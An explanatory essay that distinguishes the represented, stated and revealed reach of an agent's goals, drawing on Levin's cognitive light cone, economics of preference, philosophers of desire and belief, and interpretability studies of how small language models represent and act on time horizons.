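# Stated and revealed goal scope: thinking of distant outcomes, professing concern for them, and acting on them

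## The reach of an agent's goals

An agent's goal scope is how far its goals extend in space and time. An agent is anything that steers towards some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, an animal, a company, a computer program or, on some accounts, even a thermostat. A thermostat's goal concerns one room at the present moment, while an engineer designing a store for nuclear waste has a goal that concerns people thousands of years from now. Most cases are less clear because an agent's thoughts, words and actions can each indicate a different scope.

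A hypothetical physics teacher, Ruth, explains to her pupils every spring that in about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core, swell into a red giant, and throw off its outer layers, leaving a white dwarf. When a pupil asks, she says sincerely that she cares about the people who will be alive in the year 3000. But she has never made a choice that depended on the death of the Sun or on the year 3000. She chose her flat for the commute, her pension for the year she turns 67, and her charity, a hospice, because her father died there. If someone had convinced her at twenty that humanity would end in 2900, she would still have chosen the same flat, pension and hospice.

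Ruth's represented scope, the range of outcomes she can think of, describe or reason about, extends five billion years. Her stated scope, the range of outcomes she says she cares about, extends at least to the year 3000, though she has never claimed to care what happens to the Sun. Her revealed scope, the range of outcomes that affect her choices, extends only a few decades ahead and not many kilometres from home, as far as anyone can tell from her life so far. All three descriptions are true at once. Mistakes come from treating one scope as evidence of another, such as concluding from her astronomy lesson that she has plans for the far future, or from her pension that she lied to the pupil.

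A fourth distance is Ruth's causal reach, which is how far the effects of her actions extend, whether or not she thinks about those effects, mentions them or wants them. Even things without goals, such as landslides, have causal reach. When Ruth drives to school in a petrol car, some of the carbon dioxide from its exhaust will still be in the air in the year 3000, where it will make the climate very slightly warmer for the people she professes to care about.

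### Some terms from economics and computing

A preference is a ranking of outcomes. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from two kinds of evidence. They infer stated preferences from what people say, including answers about imagined choices, such as whether they would pay fifty euros a year to protect a forest. They infer revealed preferences from choices whose consequences the chooser faces.

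The second method descends from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to build the theory of consumer demand without appealing to what goes on in a buyer's head. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of goods *x* when she could also have afforded basket *y*. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent, so if she buys *y* on another day, *x* must be beyond her budget that day. He named the approach "revealed preference" in 1948. Because it relies on the choices people make, it provides no information about options they never had.

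The discount rate is the rate at which an outcome's weight in a decision falls with each year of delay. At a constant rate *r*, an outcome *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same outcome today. In 2026, a harm to someone living in the year 3000 is 974 years away. At a rate of 1% a year, it counts about one sixteen-thousandth as much as the same harm now; at 3%, it counts about one part in three trillion. A person with such a rate can truthfully say that she gives the year 3000 some weight, but in nearly every choice she will act as though she gave it none.

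Goal scope is a distance, but the "scope" in the economists' term "scope insensitivity" is an amount. People are scope insensitive when they value a large effect about as much as a small one, for instance when they offer no more to clean up ten lakes than to clean up one. "Insensitivity to quantity" is a safer name for this finding, since a person can ignore the number of lakes and still care a good deal about lakes on another continent.

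Ruth's three scopes can also differ in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers first train a neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The trained network can continue a passage on the death of the Sun as readily as a recipe. In post-training, the developers adjust the network further, using examples of good answers and scores that people or other programs give to its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Post-training can directly change the model's stated scope, because a model rewarded for professing concern about future generations will profess it. Its choices may or may not change as well. Those choices are also outputs, such as the option it picks in a dilemma or the command it issues when a developer lets it operate other software.

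### Levin's cognitive light cone

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has tried to put the goals of every kind of agent on one chart. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) starts from the question of how single cells, each able to look after itself, come to work together on something as large as a limb or a face. An axolotl that loses a leg regrows it from the cut and stops when the leg is complete. When experimenters put the organs of a tadpole's face in the wrong places, the eyes and jaws move along abnormal paths and still form a largely normal frog's face. Levin calls the finished face a goal in the engineer's sense, a state that a feedback system works to reach and restores after a disturbance. He does not claim that the tissue is conscious of it. The goal belongs to the cells as a group, because the layout of a face is far larger than anything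 a single cell can register.

From cases like these, he defined a Self in general by the boundary in space and time of the events it can “measure, model, and try to affect”. He called the region inside this boundary its cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show what a flash of light can reach. On his chart, time runs upwards and the three dimensions of space share the horizontal axis, with the agent in the middle at the present moment. The past events it can remember are below it, and the future events it can anticipate are above. Anything outside the shape is “mentally inaccessible” to the agent.

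A tick has a very small cone because it senses and acts on what is right next to it, with hardly any memory or foresight. A dog remembers a good deal but plans very little. Levin estimates that human memory lasts on the order of a hundred years. People also anticipate events decades ahead and often try to change things far away, sometimes across the whole planet or beyond.

These figures are illustrations, and they vary. The dog's concern ends at several miles or two weeks in one passage of the 2019 paper, and at the next town or the next month in another. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, describes something 100 miles away and two months ahead as beyond the dog's concern. None of the three descriptions includes measurements of dogs. Levin calls the chart semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before researchers in animal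 behaviour or AI can apply it. He adds that identifying a system's goals is “non-trivial empirical work”, especially for unfamiliar creatures.

The cone can also shrink, and cancer is Levin's main example. A healthy cell helps to maintain an organ for decades, often for longer than the cell itself lives. Once it loses its electrical connections to its neighbours, it treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit, and it may kill its host and itself within a year. Levin infers the change of horizon entirely from what the cells do, because cells cannot state goals. The same is true of ticks and dogs. Only people and language models can also describe their goals in words, and for them the definition gives more than one answer.

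### Three readings of the boundary

Whether the year 3000 lies inside Ruth's cone depends on which of Levin's formulations one applies. In 2019 he described the boundary as a surface that shows “what things this system can possibly care about”. Ruth can certainly care about the year 3000, since she has the concepts and says that she does. But in the sentence just before, he defined the same boundary by the most distant events that a system can measure and “attempts to regulate”, and Ruth doesn't attempt to regulate anything in the year 3000. Levin's own example of a very large human cone obscures this difference because it combines the two conditions. The people in it are “genuinely troubled by the ultimate fate of our star” and are also working towards long-distance space travel, whereas Ruth knows the star's fate but does no such work.

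The ambiguity appears again in Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where Levin clarifies that the chart shows the size of an agent's goals, not how far it can sense. The text describes these as goals that a system is capable of “representing and working toward”, but the chart's caption describes them as states that it can “possibly represent or work to change”. Ruth can represent the death of the Sun, so it falls inside her cone under the caption's “or”, but under the text's “and” it does so only if she could also do something about it.

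Doctor and his co-authors offer a stricter standard, describing what an agent cares about as “what you actively spend energy on trying to achieve despite perturbations and novel situations”. This extends the tadpole experiment to concern in general. The test is to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the agent finds another. Ruth's commute passes because she would look for another road if the usual one to school closed. The test has nothing to block in the case of her concern for the year 3000, because she has no usual way of acting on it.

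Levin had already judged people by much the same standard. In the *Technological Approach* he describes someone who locks the refrigerator at night and puts the key where her midnight self will not bother to look. The midnight self, he writes, has “a shorter cognitive boundary”, because it will trade long-term health for a full stomach now. Presumably the woman still knows what long-term health is and would still say that she wants it. Her boundary has shortened only in that she no longer acts on that wish. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which Levin wrote with the bioethicist David Resnik, stays close to this reading, taking the cone to be the region of space and time in which states “can motivate corrective action and stress”.

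The 2022 paper on Buddhism and AI also contains a third, opposing reading. Doctor and colleagues draw two cones for each agent. The physical cone holds the states that the agent could reach from its current one within the laws of physics. The care cone holds the states that it cares about, which may include some too distant in space or time to interact with it. In their chess example, a player who has lost her rooks and queen may still want a ladder checkmate, which requires rooks or a queen, so she cares about a position that she cannot reach. Other positions are possible under the rules but further ahead than she can calculate, so they fall inside her physical cone but outside her care cone. Keeping the cones separate also allows Doctor and colleagues to represent a person with ordinary powers who takes the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to help all beings everywhere.

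It is not obvious how an agent could spend energy on a state it cannot interact with. Levin and Resnik give part of an answer when they write that an agent pursues a goal if it acts to achieve it, even if it cannot succeed. A political organisation, for example, can have the goal of a just society that it will never fully bring about. By this rule, a chess player who keeps manoeuvring for her impossible checkmate has it as a goal, and her effort is observable. The rule does not cover care that produces no effort. Ruth's exhaust suggests that her physical cone may well include the year 3000, and she says she cares about that year, but she does nothing for its sake. Placing it inside her care cone would mean relying on her word, or perhaps on signs of distress when she thinks about it.

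### The restatement of 2026

Levin returned to the definition with the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) defines the cone by the size of the goals that a system can “represent and pursue”, which settles that a goal must be both represented and pursued to count. It also treats the picture in space and time as an approximation to something with more dimensions. Besides spatial range, memory and foresight, these include the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of means it has for reaching them, the structure of the problems it faces, and its “radius of care”, meaning the outcomes and other beings it is concerned about. These dimensions “do not necessarily co-vary”. A honey bee may pursue navigational goals across a large area but with little depth in time. By the same reasoning, an agent could have great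 foresight and a small radius of care, which is roughly how Ruth looks if judged by her choices.

Pezzulo and Levin also write, in a parenthesis, that a single cell can influence its surroundings over a few millimetres and milliseconds, though these short-range effects can compound into much wider ones. The wider effects extend the cell's causal reach but not the reach of its goals.

Agents' goals for something as simple as sugar can differ widely in reach. A bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar around it. A person can buy sugar and store it for a cake, and can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that outlasts her own life. An official who spends her career negotiating grain reserves meets both parts of the definition, because she thinks about distant outcomes and acts on them. Someone who reads about harvests with concern but does nothing meets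 only the first part.

Even so, the definition does not quite separate Ruth from the official, because it covers whatever a system *can* represent and pursue. The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page, likewise describes the cone as the outer boundary of the largest goal a system “can work towards”. Tomorrow, Ruth could adopt a goal about food prices in 2100 or about the year 3000. Read this way, the cone sets an upper limit on the scope of an agent's goals but does not show where below that limit they lie. It distinguishes Ruth from a dog, which cannot have a goal about food prices in 2100, but distinguishing her from the official would require looking at what the two women do.

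## Being able to think of a distant outcome

Ruth and the official who negotiates grain reserves live very differently, but they can think of the same dates. Both know what "the year 3000" means and could say something sensible about it. Represented scope measures only this ability, and it is large for anyone who uses language.

This is because a small vocabulary can name any date. The ten digits and the words "the year" are enough. A numeral of *n* digits can pick out 10<sup>*n*</sup> different years, so a ten-digit numeral can name the year the Sun dies. An eight-year-old who understands place value can name a year later than any in Ruth's astronomy lesson. Places work in much the same way, since two coordinates identify any spot on Earth, and a speaker can repeat "and a light year beyond that" as often as she likes. The limits are practical, such as a person's patience for writing long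 numerals.

Speakers differ in how much they can say about a distant date. A child who can name the year 3000 may have nothing to add, while an astronomer can describe how the sky will look then. The astronomer knows more, but both can think equally far ahead. Represented scope therefore distinguishes people from ticks and dogs but hardly distinguishes one speaker from another. Knowing that two people can both talk about the year 3000 doesn't help predict which of them would give something up for it.

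### Believing, wanting and planning

Someone who represents an outcome has it in mind as a possibility. If she believes in it, she also judges that it will happen. If she wants it, she would rather it happened than not, and if she plans for it, she acts now because of how she expects her actions to affect it. She can represent an outcome without believing in it, wanting it or planning for it, but to plan for it she must be able to represent it at least roughly.

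A cosmologist calculates that the last stars will burn out in about a hundred trillion years. She believes this as far as she trusts her equations, and she may find it a little sad. But her plans concern a paper due in March, and nothing she does is meant to hasten or delay the stars' end.

A novelist who sets a book in the year 10,000 may describe a drowned coast and the people who fish over it in far more detail than a cosmologist can describe any star. He doesn't believe in these people and might be horrified if they came to exist. His plans are for the order of the chapters and for readers next autumn. Some novelists do write to change the future, but we can't identify them by the dates in their books, because a writer without that aim could choose the same date.

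A language model can complete a sentence that begins "In the year 10,000, the people of the coast", which is about a time almost eight thousand years ahead. The model produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and how far ahead in the text its calculation extends is a separate question. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tried to measure this by using a model's internal activity at one token to predict which token it would produce several places later. Accuracy fell with distance. At eight tokens, or about half a line of print, the predictions in general text were no better than guesses from word frequency in any of the three models.

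Some text does require looking further ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later token early and suppressing that representation changes what it writes. In one case, a model writing a function to form the largest number from some digits had a pattern of activity for "sort" before it reached that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a function that did no sorting. The paper also cites earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which stored possible rhymes before writing a line of verse and failed to rhyme when researchers removed them. A model could therefore write a rhyming couplet about the year 10,000 while planning only as far as the rhyme.

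### Time spans inside a small model

Researchers mostly have to rely on what people say to learn which outcome they have in mind. With a language model, researchers can also look for the represented outcome in the network and then compare it with the option the model picks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers of a neural network. The model has 36 layers, and each one updates a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, for every token.

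The team first used probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If such a simple rule works on examples it was not trained on, the activations must contain the distinction in an accessible form. The team wrote questions with one short-term and one long-term answer, avoiding words for time. For a question about what an organisation should focus on, the short-term answer was troubleshooting, and the long-term answer was building up its culture and abilities. They gave the model a question together with one of its answers, recorded the activations at the end of the answer, and trained a separate probe for each layer on four fifths of 300 such questions.

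The best probe, at layer 26, classified 99.2% of the remaining answers correctly, or all but one in 120. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time, the same as guessing. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95% on a second set of questions, where the answers did name time spans, such as "this quarter" or "20 years".

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this a reading of the model's temporal preference. But the model made no choice in this experiment, because the researchers supplied the answer that the probe then classified. The result shows that the model represents some difference between the two kinds of answer, but it is less certain which difference. A probe at the first layer was already right about 80% of the time, which suggests that the wording alone is often enough to tell the answers apart. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation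 Addition* (2026) found a similar contrast in the larger Qwen3-32B and warns that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more local and reactive. A probe could be partly detecting those differences.

In a second experiment, the team wrote 4,588 prompts about investments, most of which stated a time horizon between one second and five centuries. They then plotted the model's activations along the few directions in which they varied most. The prompts formed clusters in order of horizon. The direction of this scale changed from token to token within the user's message and settled only at the end. Over the next few tokens, which mark the change of speaker, the scale gave way to two groups that matched the option the model was about to choose. The plots are descriptive, and the team did not formally test how well the clusters separate. Still, even a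 model small enough to run on a laptop appears to arrange time spans in order up to five hundred years, which fits the view that representing distant outcomes takes little capability.

A probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects. Activation patching can, because it changes the activations and records what happens to the answer. One pair of prompts differed only in a sentence that set a horizon of eight months. With the sentence, the model chose $20,000 in six months. Without it, the model chose $500,000 in ten years. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and then repeated one of the runs, replacing the output of a single component with its output from the other run. If *y* is the difference between the model's scores for the two options, the effect of the replacement is

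effect = (*y*<sub>patched</sub> − *y*<sub>original</sub>) / (*y*<sub>other run</sub> − *y*<sub>original</sub>)

A value of 0 means that the component made no difference, and 1 means that it accounted for the whole difference between the prompts. Over 71 pairs, the largest effect came from the attention mechanism of layer 24, which brings in information from other tokens. Replacing its output with that from the contrasting prompt removed a little over half of the difference on average, so the time information in the prompt does affect the choice.

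### The deadline test

The same team then checked whether the model's choices respected a deadline. Each of 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. In most, the model had to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated horizon, from one month to fifty years. The rest set no horizon. The informative horizons are one, two and five years, because only the smaller sum arrives in time. Across the 288 prompts with these horizons, the model chose the ten-year option 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, respectively.

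The model did well when the horizon matched one of the payment dates. At six months it always chose the smaller sum, and at ten years it always chose the larger. It failed at the horizons in between, where it mostly chose whichever option came first. Swapping the order of the options changed its choice in every pair of prompts with a two-year horizon and in 94% of pairs at one and five years. The size of the reward and the labels on the options made almost no difference.

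On any consistent reading of the prompt, the right answer doesn't depend on which option comes first. This holds even if different readings have different right answers, because an investment due in ten years could already be worth something after five.

Every wrong answer at these horizons favoured the later payment, and with no horizon the model chose the later payment 96% of the time. The test therefore does not show a model that knows about the future and neglects it. The model's activations represented the deadline, but the model failed to choose according to it. An agent can thus represent a time span, and even be influenced by it, without using it correctly. The money was imaginary, so these choices are stated preferences.

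Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a parallel case in the same layers. They gave the model chains of arithmetic, some with planted mistakes, and a probe detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain contained a mistake. They report that this information barely affected the model's confidence in its output, and they conclude that the gap between rich representation and weak influence is built into this region of the network.

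### Patience and steering

To compare models with people, the team used a questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby. It has 27 questions, each offering a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of weeks or months. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with the formula

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *V* is the value today of an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days, and *k* measures impatience. Unlike a constant discount rate, this curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. In a study by Kirby and colleagues from 1999, people who did not use drugs had a *k* of about 0.013. The team's estimates were 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, both close relatives of the model in the deadline test. A Claude model and a Gemini model also came out at 0.0016. On these figures, $100 in sixty days is worth about $56 today to the people, $87 to Qwen3-4B and $91 to the others.

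The models look five to eight times as patient as people, but this depends heavily on the method. In a second method, the researchers fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then adjusted the later sum until the model's answer changed. Measured this way, Qwen3-4B had an average *k* of 0.076, about thirty times its questionnaire figure and well above the human one. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it often refused to wait for any sum offered. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week because the smaller sum was available immediately. For both methods, the researchers told the models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job, so the figures may describe the models' idea of such a person. Neither method measures how much weight a model gives to the year 3000, because the delays are only a few months long.

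The researchers used steering to test more directly whether the short-or-long distinction affects what the model produces. They averaged the activations for long-term answers at layer 26, subtracted the average for short-term answers, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. On 20 questions, each with a set long-term and short-term answer, they scored the model by taking the average log probability per token of the long-term answer and subtracting that of the short-term answer. The most effective setting raised the score from 0.17 to 1.39, which corresponds to relative odds about 3.4 times as high (*e*<sup>1.22</sup> ≈ 3.4).

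The effect was strongest when the researchers added the difference at layers 19 to 22, and much weaker at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate. The best layer for reading a distinction is evidently not the best one for using it to change the model's behaviour. Steering also changed longer answers. Asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote more about resilience and shared vision when steered towards the long term, and more about deadlines and immediate communication when steered towards the short term. At still higher strengths, the text became incoherent. The researchers did not report whether steering could make the model respect a deadline.

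### Other models on the same test

The team ran the 960 prompts on 29 other models, and the results suggest that the gap is not a general property of language models. The strongest commercial models in the comparison, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the option that could pay out in time in 95 to 100% of cases with horizons of one to five years. Most openly available models with around four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

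Model size does not fully explain the results. The original Qwen3-4B is as large as the team's main model but had different post-training. It chose the ten-year option steadily more often as the horizon lengthened, from 55% of the time at one year to 82% at two years and 92% at five. Its choices followed the horizon more closely than those of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but only 24% of them were right.

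It is less clear why the strongest models succeeded. The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year option at horizons below ten years and almost always chose it at exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", rather than reasoning about the deadline. But the payment dates never changed, so a perfect reasoner would have switched at the same point. Better evidence for the crude rule comes from horizons of twenty and fifty years, where both options pay out in time and the larger sum is the obvious choice. At those horizons, the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to depend on the order of the options, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 stayed stable. Varying the payment dates would separate the two explanations more cleanly.

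The gap is real in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but the evidence doesn't show that it holds for language models in general. That evidence comes from a single kind of financial task, and the probes and cluster plots come from this model alone. The team repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models and found the main attention effect at a similar relative depth in each, but all nine belong to one family and none has more than 14 billion parameters. They did not examine the internals of any of the commercial models that passed the deadline test. Those models may represent deadlines more clearly than the small one does, or they may make better use of a similar representation.

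## Saying that one cares about it

Stated scope is the range of outcomes an agent says it cares about. It can extend as far as represented scope, because people can claim to care about any outcome they can think of, even one in the year 3000. But it is usually smaller, because people can describe many outcomes without claiming to care about them.

A statement of concern doesn't show how much the speaker would give up. A pupil who hears Ruth say that she cares about the people of the year 3000 can't tell whether she would give up her flat for them or only five euros.

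It is also hard to say what a sincere speaker commits herself to. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a statement of intention can be false in two ways. A man who says "I am going to plant an oak" is lying if he has no such plan. If he has the plan but never carries it out, his statement is also false, but he hasn't lied. Her example of a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys helps to locate the fault in the second case. If the man buys rice when lentils are on his list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes down lentils when the man bought rice, the mistake is in the notes.

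A teacher who says "I care about the people of the year 3000" is describing herself, and the description can be inaccurate. She is also setting a standard for what she does next, so a listener who learns that she has never acted on this concern can fairly ask why. She has committed herself at least to giving those people some weight when her choices affect them, though she hasn't promised to succeed in helping them or to put them ahead of her pupils.

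### Wishing, choosing and wanting

The oldest account of the gap between words like Ruth's and her choices is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing, by which he meant settling on something after deliberation. A person can wish to live forever, but it would be silly to say that he chose to. He can also wish for something possible that he doesn't control, such as an athlete's victory, but he can choose only what he thinks he could bring about himself. People mostly wish for ends and choose the means to them. For example, they wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them healthy.

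By this standard, nobody chooses that the people of the year 3000 will live well. The engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste wishes for it, as Ruth does, and they could express the wish in the same words, but the engineer has also chosen some means to it, such as a thicker wall or a deeper shaft. Because Aristotle limits choice to what a person "thinks could be brought about", someone convinced that nothing she does can affect the year 3000 has nothing to choose for its sake, even if she is wrong. Her inaction then reflects that belief and may have little to do with indifference.

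Aristotle observed that some people have fairly good opinions but choose what they should not, and he held that choices, unlike opinions, make people good or bad. He also thought that choices reveal character better than actions do. In his view, children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, and so does anyone who acts on the spur of the moment. Revealed scope is broader than choice in his sense, since it also includes what an agent does without deliberating.

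Anscombe tied wanting more closely to action. Her remark that “The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get”, from section 36 of *Intention*, has become a standard starting point for theories of desire. It concerns one sense of "want", in which, Anscombe argued, a person cannot want just anything they can describe. The same section raises a puzzle about people who want something that they don't suppose exists yet, such as a man who wants a wife. Anyone who wants something for the people of the year 3000 is in that position. The trying doesn't have to happen close to its object, because Anscombe took the mark of practical reasoning to be that the thing wanted lies at a distance from the particular action.

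Many philosophers treat action as the core of wanting, not just a sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this action-based theory as the most widely held account of desire. It gives the example of Nora, who on this theory desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. Her pleasure at the prospect of tea and her recurring thoughts of it are only side effects. Rival theories give such feelings and thoughts a larger role.

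Whether Ruth has a desire about the year 3000 depends on the theory of desire. She would probably be glad to learn that the year will be peaceful. If desire consists partly in such feelings, she has a faint desire about that year. On the action-based theory, she has one only if she is disposed to do something about it. She could have that disposition without ever acting on it, just as Nora still wants tea in a desert where there is none.

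The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that caring about something takes more than wanting it. A smoker can want a cigarette while rejecting that desire. In Frankfurt's account, a person who cares about something endorses her desire for it, wants the desire to continue, and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Caring thus organises her will over time, so a passing feeling is not enough. If Ruth would not mind losing her concern for the year 3000 within the next ten years, she has a kindly thought about the future but does not yet care about it in Frankfurt's sense.

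### Sincere judgment and settled habit

People can sincerely profess a belief and still not act on it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, examined several imaginary people who do this. One is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when another student does, and the bias affects her marking. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

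Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will need another route, but he drives to the bridge the next morning and again the day after.

Schwitzgebel explains these cases by distinguishing a judgment from a belief. A judgment is an event, as when Juliet considers the question and concludes, without reservation, that the races are equal. A belief is a cluster of dispositions. In Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. A person can make the judgment and acquire only some of the dispositions. Schwitzgebel argues that it is then not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job, and anyone who needs to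 know whether it is stable has to hear about the print jobs.

Other philosophers give more definite answers. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief follows Juliet's considered judgment, and Gendler calls her automatic reactions "aliefs". David Hunter holds instead that Juliet believes what her everyday conduct suggests and is alienated from that belief. Darrell Rowbottom thinks that a person's confidence can rise and fall with the situation. Schwitzgebel objects that Rowbottom's view doesn't settle what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. She can also have a biased reaction and reject it at the same moment. Rowbottom later answered such criticisms in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* and described two mechanisms that could produce the shifts.

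If what Ruth cares about shifts in a similar way, she may care about the year 3000 when she is in the classroom and hardly at all when she is at the bank. Reminding her at the bank of what she said in class should then change what she does with her money. If the reminder makes no difference, the view that her concern shifts describes her poorly.

Much of the dispute is about how to use the word "belief", as Schwitzgebel accepts. He defends the stricter use on practical grounds: if a correct judgment were enough for belief, people could too easily think themselves free of attitudes they show every day. He makes the same case in a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that we ought to care most about how people act and react overall. A critic who reserves "belief" for considered judgments could still agree with him on every fact about Juliet. Having separate names for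 stated and revealed scope makes it less necessary to settle which use is right.

The 2010 paper is about belief, and caring is more than believing, but one of its examples is close to Ruth's case. Schwitzgebel says sincerely that his family matters more to him than his work. He also leaves for work early, comes home late, thinks about philosophy on family holidays and is more elated by his own rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. Asked whether he really believes family is more important, he answers "kind of". He adds that people who sincerely avow something take on some duty to regulate themselves, because they have to live up to their words to make them true.

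His daily life with his family tests what he says, and much of his conduct counts against it. Ruth's conduct provides little evidence either way about her concern for the year 3000. Little supports it beyond what she says and perhaps her readiness to argue with anyone who calls future people unimportant. This lack of evidence can have several causes, and what we should predict she will do next depends on which one is right.

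### Four people who say the same thing

Suppose a town is deciding whether to help pay for a safer nuclear waste store nearby. At a public meeting, four residents each say, "I care about the people who will live here in a thousand years." None of them has ever done anything for those people.

Colin doesn't care about distant outcomes, but he says he does because he thinks his neighbours would despise him for admitting otherwise. In 1987, the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure, as Colin does. Kuran's examples include people in communist Eastern Europe who joined in attacks on dissidents they privately admired. The term doesn't cover a doctor who hides bad news from a dying patient, because the doctor is concealing a fact rather than a preference.

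Dana is sincere, but she only wishes those people well, much as Aristotle's spectator wishes for an athlete to win. It has never occurred to her that her wish might cost her money.

Emil has thought about it and decided that he should pay. Every month he means to, but he spends the money on something else. Aristotle's word for such a person is usually translated as "incontinent", meaning that he lacks self-control. He acts on appetite, against his own choice.

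Farah is committed. She would pay, and go to some trouble to do so, but until now she has not known of any way to help. In a passage quoted in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe wrote that a man may form an intention and do nothing about it, because something prevents him or because he changes his mind, and yet “the intention itself can be complete”. She thought such cases tempt people to look for intentions only inside the mind, and she resisted that conclusion.

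A secret ballot should reveal Colin's preference, because he can vote against the plan without his neighbours knowing. If the town can't hold one, it can use a list experiment. Researchers show a random half of the residents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "The town should spend nothing on people a thousand years from now." If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 40% of residents agree with the added statement, and none has had to admit it. The method estimates how many residents share Colin's view but cannot identify them.

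The ballot doesn't distinguish the other three, because voting requires almost no sacrifice from them. A private request for 200 euros a year might distinguish them. Dana declines and doesn't think about it again. Farah pays, and if the scheme collapses, she looks for another one, as Doctor and colleagues' test for care requires. Emil signs up but cancels in the second month, so his bank statements soon show no payments, like Dana's.

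Emil differs in that he regrets it and will accept help controlling himself. When offered a contribution that starts with his next pay rise and is hard to cancel, he takes it with some relief, like the woman in Levin's example who locks her refrigerator at night. Dana has no use for such an arrangement because she has no resolution to keep.

Any single result could mislead. Farah might refuse because she thinks the store is badly designed, or because her mother needs a nurse. Colin might pay if the town prints a list of donors. Dana might pay if the price were one euro, so a claim about anyone's revealed scope has to mention the cost and the stake. Weakness of will may also not fully explain Emil's behavior. Schwitzgebel suggests looking at how varied a person's lapses are. If Emil also finds other people's plans for the far future slightly ridiculous, and never thinks of the year 3000 when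 he judges a policy, he resembles Juliet, and is somewhere between caring and not caring.

Ruth's sincerity rules out Colin's explanation. She has never resolved to do anything for the year 3000 and then failed to do it, so she is not like Emil either. She may be like Farah, but charities and campaigns for future generations exist, and she has presumably heard of some over the years. Her record suggests she is more like Dana, though her response to one well-chosen request would be better evidence than her whole life so far.

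### The Bodhisattva vow

A solemn vow looks like the best case for the view that words alone can extend an agent's goals. Doctor and colleagues discuss the Bodhisattva vow, which they give as “for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening”. They imagine someone whose concerns are already very large by human standards, such as a person who studies distant galaxies to prepare for space travel many generations from now. They argue that if she takes the vow, her commitment alone expands the boundary of her concern “from finite to infinite” because of “the way that the vow is formulated”.

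They also grant that nobody is likely to feel such a change at the ceremony. The person's life will in many ways "unfold just as before", with ordinary human circumstances and limits. To show both the change and these limits, they draw her physical cone, the small region she can affect, inside an unlimited care cone.

This is more plausible than it may sound, because a vow expresses an intention. Like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, it isn't made false by not having been carried out yet. The new Bodhisattva intends to go wherever there are beings and to help them, and that intention, like Farah's, can be complete before she has done anything. Doctor and colleagues add the condition that she must understand what the vow says, so reciting it in a language she doesn't know would not widen her concern.

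The vow is also a way of changing oneself. Doctor and colleagues argue that people can't control their thoughts from one moment to the next. To control her next thought, a person would have to know it already, so she would only be rethinking it, or else each controlled thought would need an earlier one to control it. But she can take up practices that, over a long period, change the kinds of thoughts she tends to have. They present the vow as a strategy of this sort, a goal of enlarging one's own goals. Traditionally, taking the vow for the first time is seen as starting a path and committing to keep cultivating the attitude. This fits well with Frankfurt's account of caring. The new Bodhisattva may not yet feel much for beings in other galaxies, but she has undertaken to make herself care and to continue caring.

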